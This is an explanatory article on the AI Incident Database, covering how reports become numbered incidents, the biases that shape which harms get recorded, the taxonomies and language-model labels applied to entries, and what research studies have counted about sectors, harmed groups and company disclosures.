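# What studies of the AI Incident Database have counted, and what the counts show

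## How an event becomes an entry in the database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public catalogue of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone or something. Its entries range from car crashes to invented citations in court filings, and most are based on news stories. Several research groups have sorted and counted these entries to find out which harms occur, who suffers them, and whether they are becoming more common. The reliability of their counts depends first on how an event gets into the database.

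In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor wrote that the AI Incident Database (AIID) was built because companies kept repeating the same mistakes with AI for lack of a common record. He modelled it partly on the US National Transportation Safety Board's searchable database of accidents and near-accidents, which includes flight data and the findings of expert investigators. He gives this record-keeping part of the credit for the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. His other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of known software flaws. Each flaw on the list has a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way, and AIID entries are numbered for the same reason.

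The database was meant mainly for practical use. Someone about to launch an automatic translation feature could search for "translate" and find the case of a man who was arrested after his "good morning" post was translated as "attack them". McGregor also hoped researchers would put the database to a much more demanding use by following AI failures across whole populations, for instance to see how the rate of incidents involving policing changes over time.

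The Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and civil society groups, sponsored the project, which opened to the public in November 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*. In the launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, McGregor thanked people who had handed over their informal lists of AI failures, and the first holdings came to more than 1,000 documents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate organisation, now runs the database. The database's *About* page lists McGregor as executive director, Daniel Atherton as lead editor, and only those two as incident editors. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the American safety organisation UL Research Institutes, supplies engineers and other support.

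### Incidents, reports and issues

People still argue about what counts as AI, so the AI Incident Database lacks the clear definitions that aviation has for its records. It accepts or rejects material under a set of rules that grows with experience. The current rules are in a manual for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Incident 1825 is a simple case. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved away from a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, injuring nobody.

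A report is one document filed under an incident, usually a newspaper article. For the Toyooka crash, it is the city's notice suspending the bus service. One incident can have many reports. Incident 3, which covers the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, already had 18 when McGregor described the database in 2021.

The AIID keeps issues separate from incidents. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to happen or be detected. Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Editor's Story*, mention a cybersecurity firm's tests of how quickly an AI system called PassGAN could crack passwords, which count as an issue because they had no victim.

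The word "alleged" makes the present definition broader than McGregor's of 2021, which covered systems that had caused harm or very nearly caused it. An event now qualifies if a public source alleges this and gives adequate grounds, and the editors do not undertake to verify each claim independently. Entries in the aviation database, on which the AIID was modeled, are based on official investigations, while the AIID relies on published accounts.

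### From a news story to a numbered entry

Incident 1824 shows how an event usually enters the AI Incident Database (AIID). On 2 September 2026, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that prosecutors in Taipei had indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The ring had allegedly taken at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people with the help of voice-cloning software. The AIID had no part in the investigation or the news report.

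Next somebody has to submit the article, which anyone can do through a form on the website. The contributor enters the link, title, author, date and full text, marks whether the article concerns an incident or an issue, and adds the incident number if the event already has one.

An editor then decides what to do with it. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge cause, they suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Romance scammers operated for years without cloned voices, so applying this test to the Taiwanese ring takes some judgement. Other cases are clearer. A wrong answer from a chatbot is usually no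 more than an issue if nobody relied on it, and an outage that merely annoys thousands of users stays out of the database.

Before creating a new entry, the editor searches the existing ones for the event. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local newspaper's story establishes the incident, and if a regulator later opens an inquiry, the editor adds its notice to the same incident. Repeat events involving the same system, which the AIID calls variants, are harder to place. If the event is new, it receives a number, a title, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the alleged developer, the alleged user of the system and the harmed parties, as far as the sources support them. The title of the Taiwanese entry mentions the ring, the voice-changing software and the number of victims, and keeps the word "allegedly". If a court convicted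 the ring's members, the editor would add the news to that entry as another report.

The database has one entry for a case with more than 20,000 alleged victims and one for a bus that scraped a wall. An incident count is the number of events, as editors have separated them, and doesn't show how many people each event hurt.

Entries can also appear long after the events. The Taiwanese story appeared on the database's home page dated 14 November, more than ten weeks after the news agency published it, and the ring began operating in 2022. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new incident numbers for May, June and July 2026, including one for an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

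### How large it is, and who fills it

In mid-November 2026 the newest entry on the home page of the AI Incident Database was Incident 1828. The database held fewer incidents than that, because editors sometimes find that two entries describe one event and retire one of the numbers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of 1,460 incidents from earlier in the year. By then contributors had sent in 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones.

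The database has 123 named contributors, but its leaderboard credits one of them, Atherton, with 3,336 submissions. It also shows 934 anonymous submissions, the same figure that Mengesha and colleagues give, so the two tallies probably date from about the same time. If so, Atherton supplied 57% of all submissions, and the other 122 named contributors sent 1,596 between them. The leaderboard also credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, which would be roughly six in ten. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors send in an article about an AI failure when they happen to read one. Some set up keyword alerts, or use language models and machine translation to search the press in other languages.

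So few people search for incidents that one person's choice of what to look for can visibly affect the data. In the spring of 2026, after noticing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that media outside the country had overlooked. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo. Atherton says that the cluster is partly a product of this search and doesn't measure how often such incidents happen there. A similar search of the press in many other small countries would presumably also turn up incidents that the AIID lacks.

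### Six filters between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the whole path, from the harm itself to the finished entry, as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm happens in a form that somebody can notice.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
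- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A harm has to pass all six. One that fails at attribution never gets the chance to fail at capture, and doing well at five filters is no compensation for failing at one. This is why the losses multiply. If $p_1$ is the chance of passing the first filter, $p_2$ the chance of passing the second for an event that has passed the first, and so on, then the chance of ending up in the database is

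$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

An example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a robotaxi kills a pedestrian in a large American city, and elsewhere a bank's model gives a woman an unfairly low credit score because of the district she lives in. All the numbers in the table are made up.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 0.30 |
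| Attribution | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Recording | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Disclosure | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Capture | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Scope | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Chance of an entry | 0.81 | 0.00135 |

On these numbers, the driverless car crash has about four chances in five of becoming an entry, and the credit score about one in 740. A death in the street is hard to overlook, the car has no driver to blame, the police write a report, and reporters arrive within the hour. The woman who was refused a loan knows only that the bank turned her down. She cannot see how it treated applicants from other districts and may not know that software made the decision, and the bank does not want to publicise its records.

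The differences at the six filters multiply to a factor of about 600. The largest single difference, at disclosure, is a factor of nine or ten. If a thousand events of each kind took place, the database would hold about 812 crashes and one or two biased credit scores. A reader who treated its entries as a representative sample of AI harm would conclude that biased credit scoring hardly ever happens.

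Nobody knows an event's real chances of entering the database, because events that left no trace can't be counted. Mengesha and colleagues therefore give no percentages, but sort harms into three broad bands. The harms most likely to enter are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, and they affect particular people who speak English and have the means to make themselves heard. Examples are a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads across social media and a fatal collision that a regulator investigates. The middle band contains cases that leave a record but meet some obstacle, such as algorithmic bias that surfaces through a lawsuit, or terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security. The harms least likely to enter are slow and diffuse, and affect poor or remote populations in unregulated fields where the organisation responsible has reason to stay silent.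 An example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, until the lender replaces it without anyone having named the problem.

Atherton and McGregor describe the same bias from the editors' perspective. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations or in routine administration. They also warn that a lack of records for a sector or country is not evidence that nothing went wrong there.

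Most of this bias comes from what people notice and what newspapers print, but the editors set the scope filter themselves. They require a specific event, so they record a study that finds a statistical disparity, but has no identifiable cases behind it, as an issue rather than an incident. This seems a sensible way to keep incidents distinct from one another, but it means the incident count excludes comparisons of thousands of applicants, which are probably the best way to expose a biased credit model.

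The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor in which software does the work of contributors and editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service called Event Registry, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (roughly what the AIID calls issues) and unrelated stories. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. This is probably one reason why the monitor had recorded about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026.

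## How editors divide and classify incidents

The OECD's software separates one event from the next partly by a four-day rule. AIID editors use their judgement, and some events have no obvious boundary. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the cases editors find hardest. All five authors work on the database or on its taxonomies, the sets of categories that annotators apply to incidents. Besides Atherton and McGregor, they are Kevin Paeth, who helped write the database's definitions; Nikiforos Pittaras, who maintains one taxonomy; and Heather Frase, who helped develop another.

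Paeth and colleagues looked through more than 750 incidents for entries that were hard to fit to the editing rules. They grouped the difficulties into four overlapping themes: unclear timing, repeated events, harm to society as a whole, and facts that outsiders cannot know. The findings are qualitative, and the paper does not report how many incidents are ambiguous, so readers cannot work out an error margin from it. It is useful because it describes cases where editors could reasonably have arrived at a different count.

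### One scandal or thousands of incidents

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has a single entry, Incident 101. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

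Paeth and colleagues cannot say when this incident began, because it is unclear when the faulty components became part of the authority's decisions. Its end is also unclear, since the authorities took many of the children into foster care and the families' financial burdens were severe. The AI Incident Database still requires a single date, and its entry for the scandal uses 1 September 2018, so a table of incidents by year places everything that happened to these families in 2018.

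For cases like this, Atherton and McGregor give editors a list of dates to try in order. The date of the harmful event comes first, then the date when harm first occurred. If editors can't establish either, they can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the article they are working from. A yearly total therefore counts some incidents by the date of the harm and others by the date of a lawsuit or news report.

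It is equally unclear how many incidents the scandal should count as. Paeth and colleagues see a tension between treating it as one event and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. Suppose the authority accused 20,000 parents, the low end of "tens of thousands". As one entry among 750, the scandal makes up 0.13% of the database. With one entry per parent, the database would hold 20,749 incidents, and 96% of them would be about Dutch childcare benefits. The second count would come closer to measuring how many people AI has hurt, but it would be almost useless for finding out what else goes wrong.

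Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. The AIID has an entry for Kremlin-linked groups that allegedly used generative AI to spread propaganda across Latin America, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor now allow editors to record both a campaign and one of its episodes, if the episode has its own date, victim or consequences. They warn against creating an entry for every post, but one fake video can still contribute to two incidents.

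### Repeated failures and the "variant" proposal

Many AI products fail repeatedly in the same way. Some Tesla failures have their own entries in the AI Incident Database, such as a sudden stop in a tunnel that caused a pile-up, and Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. But *Incident 711* covers an American regulator's investigation that linked Autopilot to more than a dozen deaths and hundreds of crashes. Paeth and colleagues explain that sources often group such accidents together without the details editors would need to separate them. A count of Tesla entries therefore gives the traffic-light error the same weight as the hundreds of crashes in Incident 711.

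Chatbots make the problem much larger. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, and in one out of a million it gave a harmful answer that somebody acted on, there would be 100 such events a day. In about two weeks, there would be as many events as there are incidents in the whole AIID.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a category called the variant, an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already on file. The paper proposed it because editors could not research every event by hand, and generative models were expected to add many more. McGregor and colleagues wrote on the database's blog that they expected the growth curve of incidents to "soon become vertical".

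McGregor and colleagues illustrated their proposal with facial recognition at Israeli military checkpoints. The AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems, but none described a known misidentification of a Palestinian, so editors had not created an incident. The first known misidentification would become an incident, and each later one would be a variant of it. Each variant would have an extended number, such as AIID:900.2 for variant 2 of Incident 900. The proposal would save editors time and give developers large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which they could use in safety tests.

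Editors can record repeated events as variants, which don't add to the number of incidents. This makes the workload manageable, but a system that has failed once and one that has failed ten thousand times can both count as one incident. Atherton and McGregor let editors create a new incident for a repeat event if a variant would obscure different actors, places, official responses or historical significance. A product's incident count can therefore rise because the product fails more often, or because editors more often list repeats as separate incidents.

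Even deciding whether a new report belongs to an existing incident takes judgement. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues warn that editors working by hand may be inconsistent. Using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, they trained and compared programs that rank existing incidents by similarity to a new report. Such a ranking would help an editor find the Dutch scandal's entry, but the editor would still have to decide whether the scandal needs more than one entry.

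### Harm to society and uncertain causes

In incident 348, which has no identifiable victim, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether these users were directly harmed, but they see a considerable danger to society if polarising political debate is a harm in itself. The AIID includes such cases, which they consider perhaps the hardest to compare with others. Editors now file purely statistical findings as issues, so a similar study of YouTube would probably not be counted as an incident today, and a fall in such incidents could result from this change in the rules.

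The last difficulty is missing information. Only the company knows some facts, such as how its model works. Other facts are unavailable to everyone, for example because the operator never kept adequate logs or somebody destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

It can be impossible to know whether AI caused the harm at all, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. McGregor and colleagues raise this problem about the checkpoints, where the people running them might have caused the same harms without facial recognition. In the Netherlands, the algorithm was only part of the cause, and nobody can know how many families officials would still have accused without it. Some entries would presumably be removed from the database if the truth were known, but nobody knows how many.

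Paeth and colleagues do not think this uncertainty should discourage anyone from collecting incidents, since aviation and cybersecurity databases have had similar problems. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as open questions when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

### Two taxonomies for part of the database

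Once an incident has an entry, annotators can classify it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built the first taxonomy for the AIID. McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that CSET's annotators had applied the taxonomy to every incident in the database by July 2021. Later taxonomies have covered a much smaller share of incidents.

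CSET's second version, the AI Harm Taxonomy, separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy, usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Some AIID incidents don't meet CSET's own test for AI harm, which requires an entity that experienced a harm event or issue directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system.

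Pittaras and McGregor developed the other taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), to find technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how an annotator works backwards from a news story. In the case of the man arrested over a mistranslated "good morning", the system's goal is clearly translation. The annotator looks up other translation incidents and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer what kind of model was probably involved and then what probably went wrong with it. The annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certain and "potential" if it is only probable, and supports it with passages from the reports.

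In the first 41 incidents they labelled, Pittaras and McGregor marked 51% of the labels as potential rather than known, and the average incident had 3.78 technical causes. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now lists distributional bias, a skew in the data, as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. Including potential failures therefore raises the count from 39 to as many as 64.

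By 2024 annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 incidents and the GMF taxonomy to 188. The database held more than 750 incidents, so these were at most 29% and 25% of the total. Percentages from either taxonomy describe the labelled incidents and can be far off for the rest. If 107 of the 214 incidents, or half, involved tangible harm, the share in a database of 750 could be anywhere from 14% to 86%, depending on the 536 unlabelled ones. If CSET had picked the 214 at random, the true share would very likely be within six points of 50%, but Paeth and colleagues do not describe a random selection. They present the CSET labels as an illustration of what annotation can do.

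The published charts make it easy to calculate percentages from the wrong total. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, the sector counts headed "All AIID Incidents" add up to 268 labels, although the database held 1,460 incidents earlier in 2026. The 82 labels for information and communication are 31% of the labels, but that number is only 6% of the incidents. Limiting the chart to incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm leaves 174 labels.

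Annotators also disagree about the same incident. For CSET, two people independently classify each incident, and others review their work. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and questions reduced the disagreement, but some remained, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because it is often unclear whether it happened or only could have.

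They do not measure the disagreement, but a small test with related categories gives a rough idea of it. Two experts rated ten AIID incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that severity ratings from a single annotator are not very reliable.

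Deepfakes cause a different problem, because GMF classifies technical failures. A deepfake used to deceive voters or steal money has usually worked as its maker intended, so there is no failure to label. Paeth and colleagues suggest leaving such incidents out of GMF. That is reasonable for engineers looking for faults, but it would exclude a large part of the current database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. In the GMF data, by contrast, the most common known goals are autonomous driving and face recognition.

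### Labels from language models

Hand labelling has not kept up with the database's growth. If every incident in the CSET charts has at least one sector label, CSET's annotators have labelled at most 268 incidents, a smaller share of the database than in 2024. Language models have labelled far more incidents.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends the reports on each incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The model summarises the incident, identifies the harms, and assigns categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as misinformation or malicious use. In response to a second request, it rates severity using only the list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes.

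| Taxonomy | Labelled by | Incidents labelled | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy, 2024 | People | 214 | At most 29% |
| GMF, 2024 | People | 188 | At most 25% |
| CSET harm taxonomy, 2026 | People | At most 268 | At most 18% |
| MIT categories on the AIID website, 2026 | Language model | 988 | About 68% |
| MIT categories on MIT's own tracker | Language model | 1,600 | All, according to MIT |

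The figure of 988 comes from the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, and the figure of 1,600 comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Sidhu and colleagues write that no taxonomy covers the full database in practice. This is consistent with the labels on the database's website but not with MIT's description of its tracker.

Near-complete coverage removes most of the sampling problem, but the labels can still be wrong. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. In the 2026 test, the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight language models with the two experts' agreed answers. On severity, cause and type of risk, several models matched those answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but four did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the team rewrote its instructions,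 Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five sets of categories. This is encouraging, but the team had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents, and the standard for severity was low because the experts often disagreed. The team plans a larger test and will relabel the whole database with the new model and instructions, so percentages may change even for old incidents.

The tool also assigns each incident only one risk domain. If a chatbot gives someone false information and leaks their private data, the incident can count under misinformation or privacy, but not both.

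## What the content studies found: sectors, ethical issues and harmed groups

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, point out that the AIID has no field for an incident's sector or country. To find out in which industries or countries AI goes wrong, researchers have to read the entries and devise their own categories. Wei and Zhou (2022) did this by hand in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, while the database was still small. They thought government and company ethics guidelines were too vague to help developers, and wanted to show which problems occur in practice.

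### 150 incidents sorted by hand

Wei and Zhou chose 150 incidents "with detailed information", mainly from the AIID, that took place between 2010 and 2021. They don't explain how they chose the incidents or name their other sources. The highest incident number among their examples is 142, so they may have taken nearly every incident in the database at the time.

They had no list of categories to begin with, and let the categories emerge from their reading. The two of them labelled the incidents independently and measured their agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

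$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often the two coders disagree, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if the same labels were assigned at random. Again, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.94 across all 21 categories and was exactly 1 for 12 of them. It was only 0.44 for recruitment, because one coder put cases of software dismissing employees under recruitment and the other under the supervision of workers.

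In a rare category, a few disagreements can produce such a low figure. The first author coded ten incidents as recruitment. Suppose the second coder had given only three of those ten that label. The two would disagree on 7 of 150 incidents, so $D_o$ is 0.0467. Together they would have used the label 13 times out of a possible 300, and assigning 13 labels at random gives a $D_e$ of 0.0832. Alpha is then 0.44, although the coders agree on 143 incidents. But if the second coder had put the other seven under supervision, that category would have grown from 14 incidents to 21 and overtaken autonomous driving. Wei and Zhou used the first author's coding for their final results, so the ranking partly depends on one person's view of where dismissals belong.

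Wei and Zhou met regularly to refine the coding, and the average of 0.94 is the agreement they reached in the end. Two people who had not worked together would probably agree less often using the same definitions.

| Application area | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Intelligent service robots | 31 |
| Language and vision models | 27 |
| Autonomous driving | 17 |
| Intelligent recommendation | 14 |
| Identity authentication | 14 |
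| AI supervision of workers | 14 |
| Smart healthcare | 10 |
| AI recruitment | 10 |
| Predictive policing | 5 |
| Smart finance | 4 |
| AI games | 2 |
| Smart home | 2 |
| AI education | 2 |
| Total | 152 |

| Ethical issue | Labels | Share of labels | Share of the 150 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | 48 | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Racial discrimination | 38 | 20.4% | 25.3% |
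| Physical safety | 32 | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | 22 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Gender discrimination | 19 | 10.2% | 12.7% |
| Privacy | 12 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Unethical (illegal) use | 11 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Mental health | 4 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Total | 186 | 100% | 124% |

The area counts add up to 152 and the issue counts to 186, because an incident can have more than one label. As in the CSET charts, Wei and Zhou's percentages are shares of labels, so bad performance is listed at 25.8% (48 of 186 labels) although it affected 32% of incidents (48 of 150).

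Service robots come first partly because of how Wei and Zhou defined the category. It includes factory robots that injure workers as well as chatbots that make offensive remarks, and chatbots would fit just as well under language and vision models. Moving only the three chatbot incidents that Wei and Zhou give as examples would put that category first, by 30 incidents to 28. The largest ethical issue is similarly broad. It includes Elon Musk's admission that robots had slowed Tesla's production, which was a business problem and hardly an ethical one.

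Some shares differ less between studies. CSET classified 24% of the early database under physical health and safety, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. This is close to Wei and Zhou's 21%, even though the two groups devised their categories separately. The shares for gender are also fairly close. In a larger sample of 551 AIID incidents, *AI for All* (2024) counted 189 that concerned diversity and inclusion. Race was the most common attribute, and gender was involved in 60 incidents, or 11% of the full sample, compared with 13% in Wei and Zhou's study.

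### Countries and guidelines

Wei and Zhou placed 89 incidents in the United States, China and the United Kingdom and called another 40 "global", which leaves 21 for all other countries combined. They connect this to where AI companies are based, but the location of newspapers would explain it equally well, and Wei and Zhou's data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. In May 2024 Agarwal and Nene found that the Guardian was the AIID's largest single source of reports, with 143, followed by The Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post and Wired.

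The "global" incidents are a mixed group too. One, Incident 14, is the finding that widely used language software associates men with programming and women with homemaking. It affects people everywhere but has no date, place or particular victim, and editors would probably file it as an issue under the current rules.

Wei and Zhou also compared their results with an earlier review of 84 ethics guidelines, in which the three most frequent principles were transparency, fairness and the avoidance of harm. They conclude that the guidelines and the incidents are consistent. This is reasonable for fairness, since racial and gender discrimination account for 57 labels. It is also reasonable for the avoidance of harm, since physical safety accounts for 32 labels, although almost any incident would fit under that principle.

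The data give no support for transparency, because none of the eight issues is a lack of transparency. Wei and Zhou did not label incidents by whether anyone could explain how the system worked, so they have no count to compare with the guidelines, though they argue, perhaps rightly, that many failures happen because nobody can. Their most common issue, bad performance, doesn't clearly match any of the three principles.

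### Whom AI harmed, and who responded

For *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded all 962 incidents then in the database, along with their 4,743 reports, in March 2025. This was more than six times the size of Wei and Zhou's sample three years earlier. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and who had built and used the system.

AI harmed the public in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. The groups overlap, so these figures add up to more than 100% even without the other five groups, which include employees and organisations. "The public" means people doing everyday things they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. Richards and colleagues also include people targeted by scammers. Vulnerable individuals are people harmed because of a characteristic such as age, race or poverty. A pupil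 harmed at school counts as a vulnerable individual because they are a child, and as a member of the public because they have to be there.

The choice of categories affects these counts too, as it did for Wei and Zhou, whose eight issues include race and gender but not age or politics. In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to extract 1,513 harmed subjects from 5,300 reports on 1,200 AIID incidents. Age and political identity came up about as often as race and gender. They also found harm up to three times as high for certain combinations of identities, including adolescent girls and upper-class political elites. The result for political elites is to be expected in a database built on news stories, since a fake video of a minister would be reported almost anywhere.

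Richards and colleagues found that in almost 45% of incidents, the same organisation had both developed and deployed the system. Large technology companies were involved in 68% of those cases. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of incidents, and about 80% of these involved deepfakes. In a typical case, a couple in Canada received a call in which a clone of their son's voice asked for money for legal fees.

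Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged reports that contain a response, which the database defines as an official public statement from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. The hope was that companies would explain what had gone wrong, much as they do in cybersecurity. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports that editors had tagged, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five, about 3%, met the definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Even these five contained little about what the company had learned or would do differently.

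Most of the rest recorded what other people did. AI-generated nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023, and the incident has 21 tagged responses. They show parents organising meetings, police struggling to investigate without having recovered any images, and members of Congress reintroducing a bill. Richards and colleagues argue from such material that the AIID is better suited to studying accountability than technical failure. Journalists seldom know why a model failed, but they can report who complained, who apologised and who changed the law.

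This seems right about individual cases like Westfield. The statistical evidence is weaker. The developer is also the deployer in 45% of the incidents in the database but only 33% of those with responses. Richards and colleagues take this as some evidence that a known responsible party does not make a response more likely. But the 33% is 16 incidents out of 48, where one would expect about 22, and a gap this size could well be chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer make up 29% of those with responses, three times their share of the database. That difference is too large to be chance, but it reflects protests by victims and lawmakers and doesn't measure how often responsible companies respond.

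Richards and colleagues also find tentative evidence that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to ordinary users. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay harmed users, but opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. So few cases cannot rule out other reasons for the difference.

Incidents have between 1 and 58 reports, but the study does not use these counts to measure public attention, because a single submitter often adds most of an incident's reports. One of these submitters said they stopped when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. An incident with 20 reports may therefore have had less coverage than one with five.

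The same problem affects responses, although Richards and colleagues emphasize it less there. They treat the near absence of responses to wrongful arrests and other harms by governments as a worrying sign that nobody is challenging them. But a police department's statement appears in the database only if somebody finds it, submits it and tags it. A missing response could mean that the department said nothing, or just that the submitter stopped following the incident.

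### Generative AI, children and company filings

More recent studies often add entries from other databases, so their results do not describe the AIID alone. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection that also includes controversies about AI. They selected 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Two of them coded the incidents by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. Malicious use was the most common cause, in 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, where a system presents invented information as fact, contributed to 56.

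Most of the harm in this sample fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. Velázquez and colleagues, by contrast, looked at 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that the great majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues conclude from this contrast that generative AI causes a different pattern of harm. That is plausible, but differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since Richards and colleagues also covered all kinds of AI and found harm to users in only 35% of incidents.

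Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID, so this is in effect a study of the OECD's data. The largest category of harm to individual children was damage to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, of which 316 were cases of sexualisation.

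Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on 150 incidents before the coders discussed their differences, a stricter test than Wei and Zhou describe. Alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for causes. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional. Wei and Zhou's recruitment category, at 0.44, is below the range for even tentative conclusions.

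Two studies measured how often companies tell investors about AI incidents, and their results appear to conflict. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used only the AIID. They matched 307 of the 1,597 incidents in a July 2026 snapshot to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission for the 12 months after each incident. Companies specifically disclosed four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled the AIID with the AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, used language models to classify 9,001 incidents, and compared 1,901 of them with company filings. They counted about half of the 1,901 as disclosed.

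The difference comes from what each study counts as disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues count a filing that mentions the same type of risk, so a general warning that chatbots can produce harmful content counts as disclosing the incident in which Google's Gemini told a student to die. Chincholikar and Chawla required the company to mention the event itself. By that stricter measure the two studies agree closely, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 1.7% of the specific incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla also found general language about AI risk accompanying 278 of their 307 incidents.

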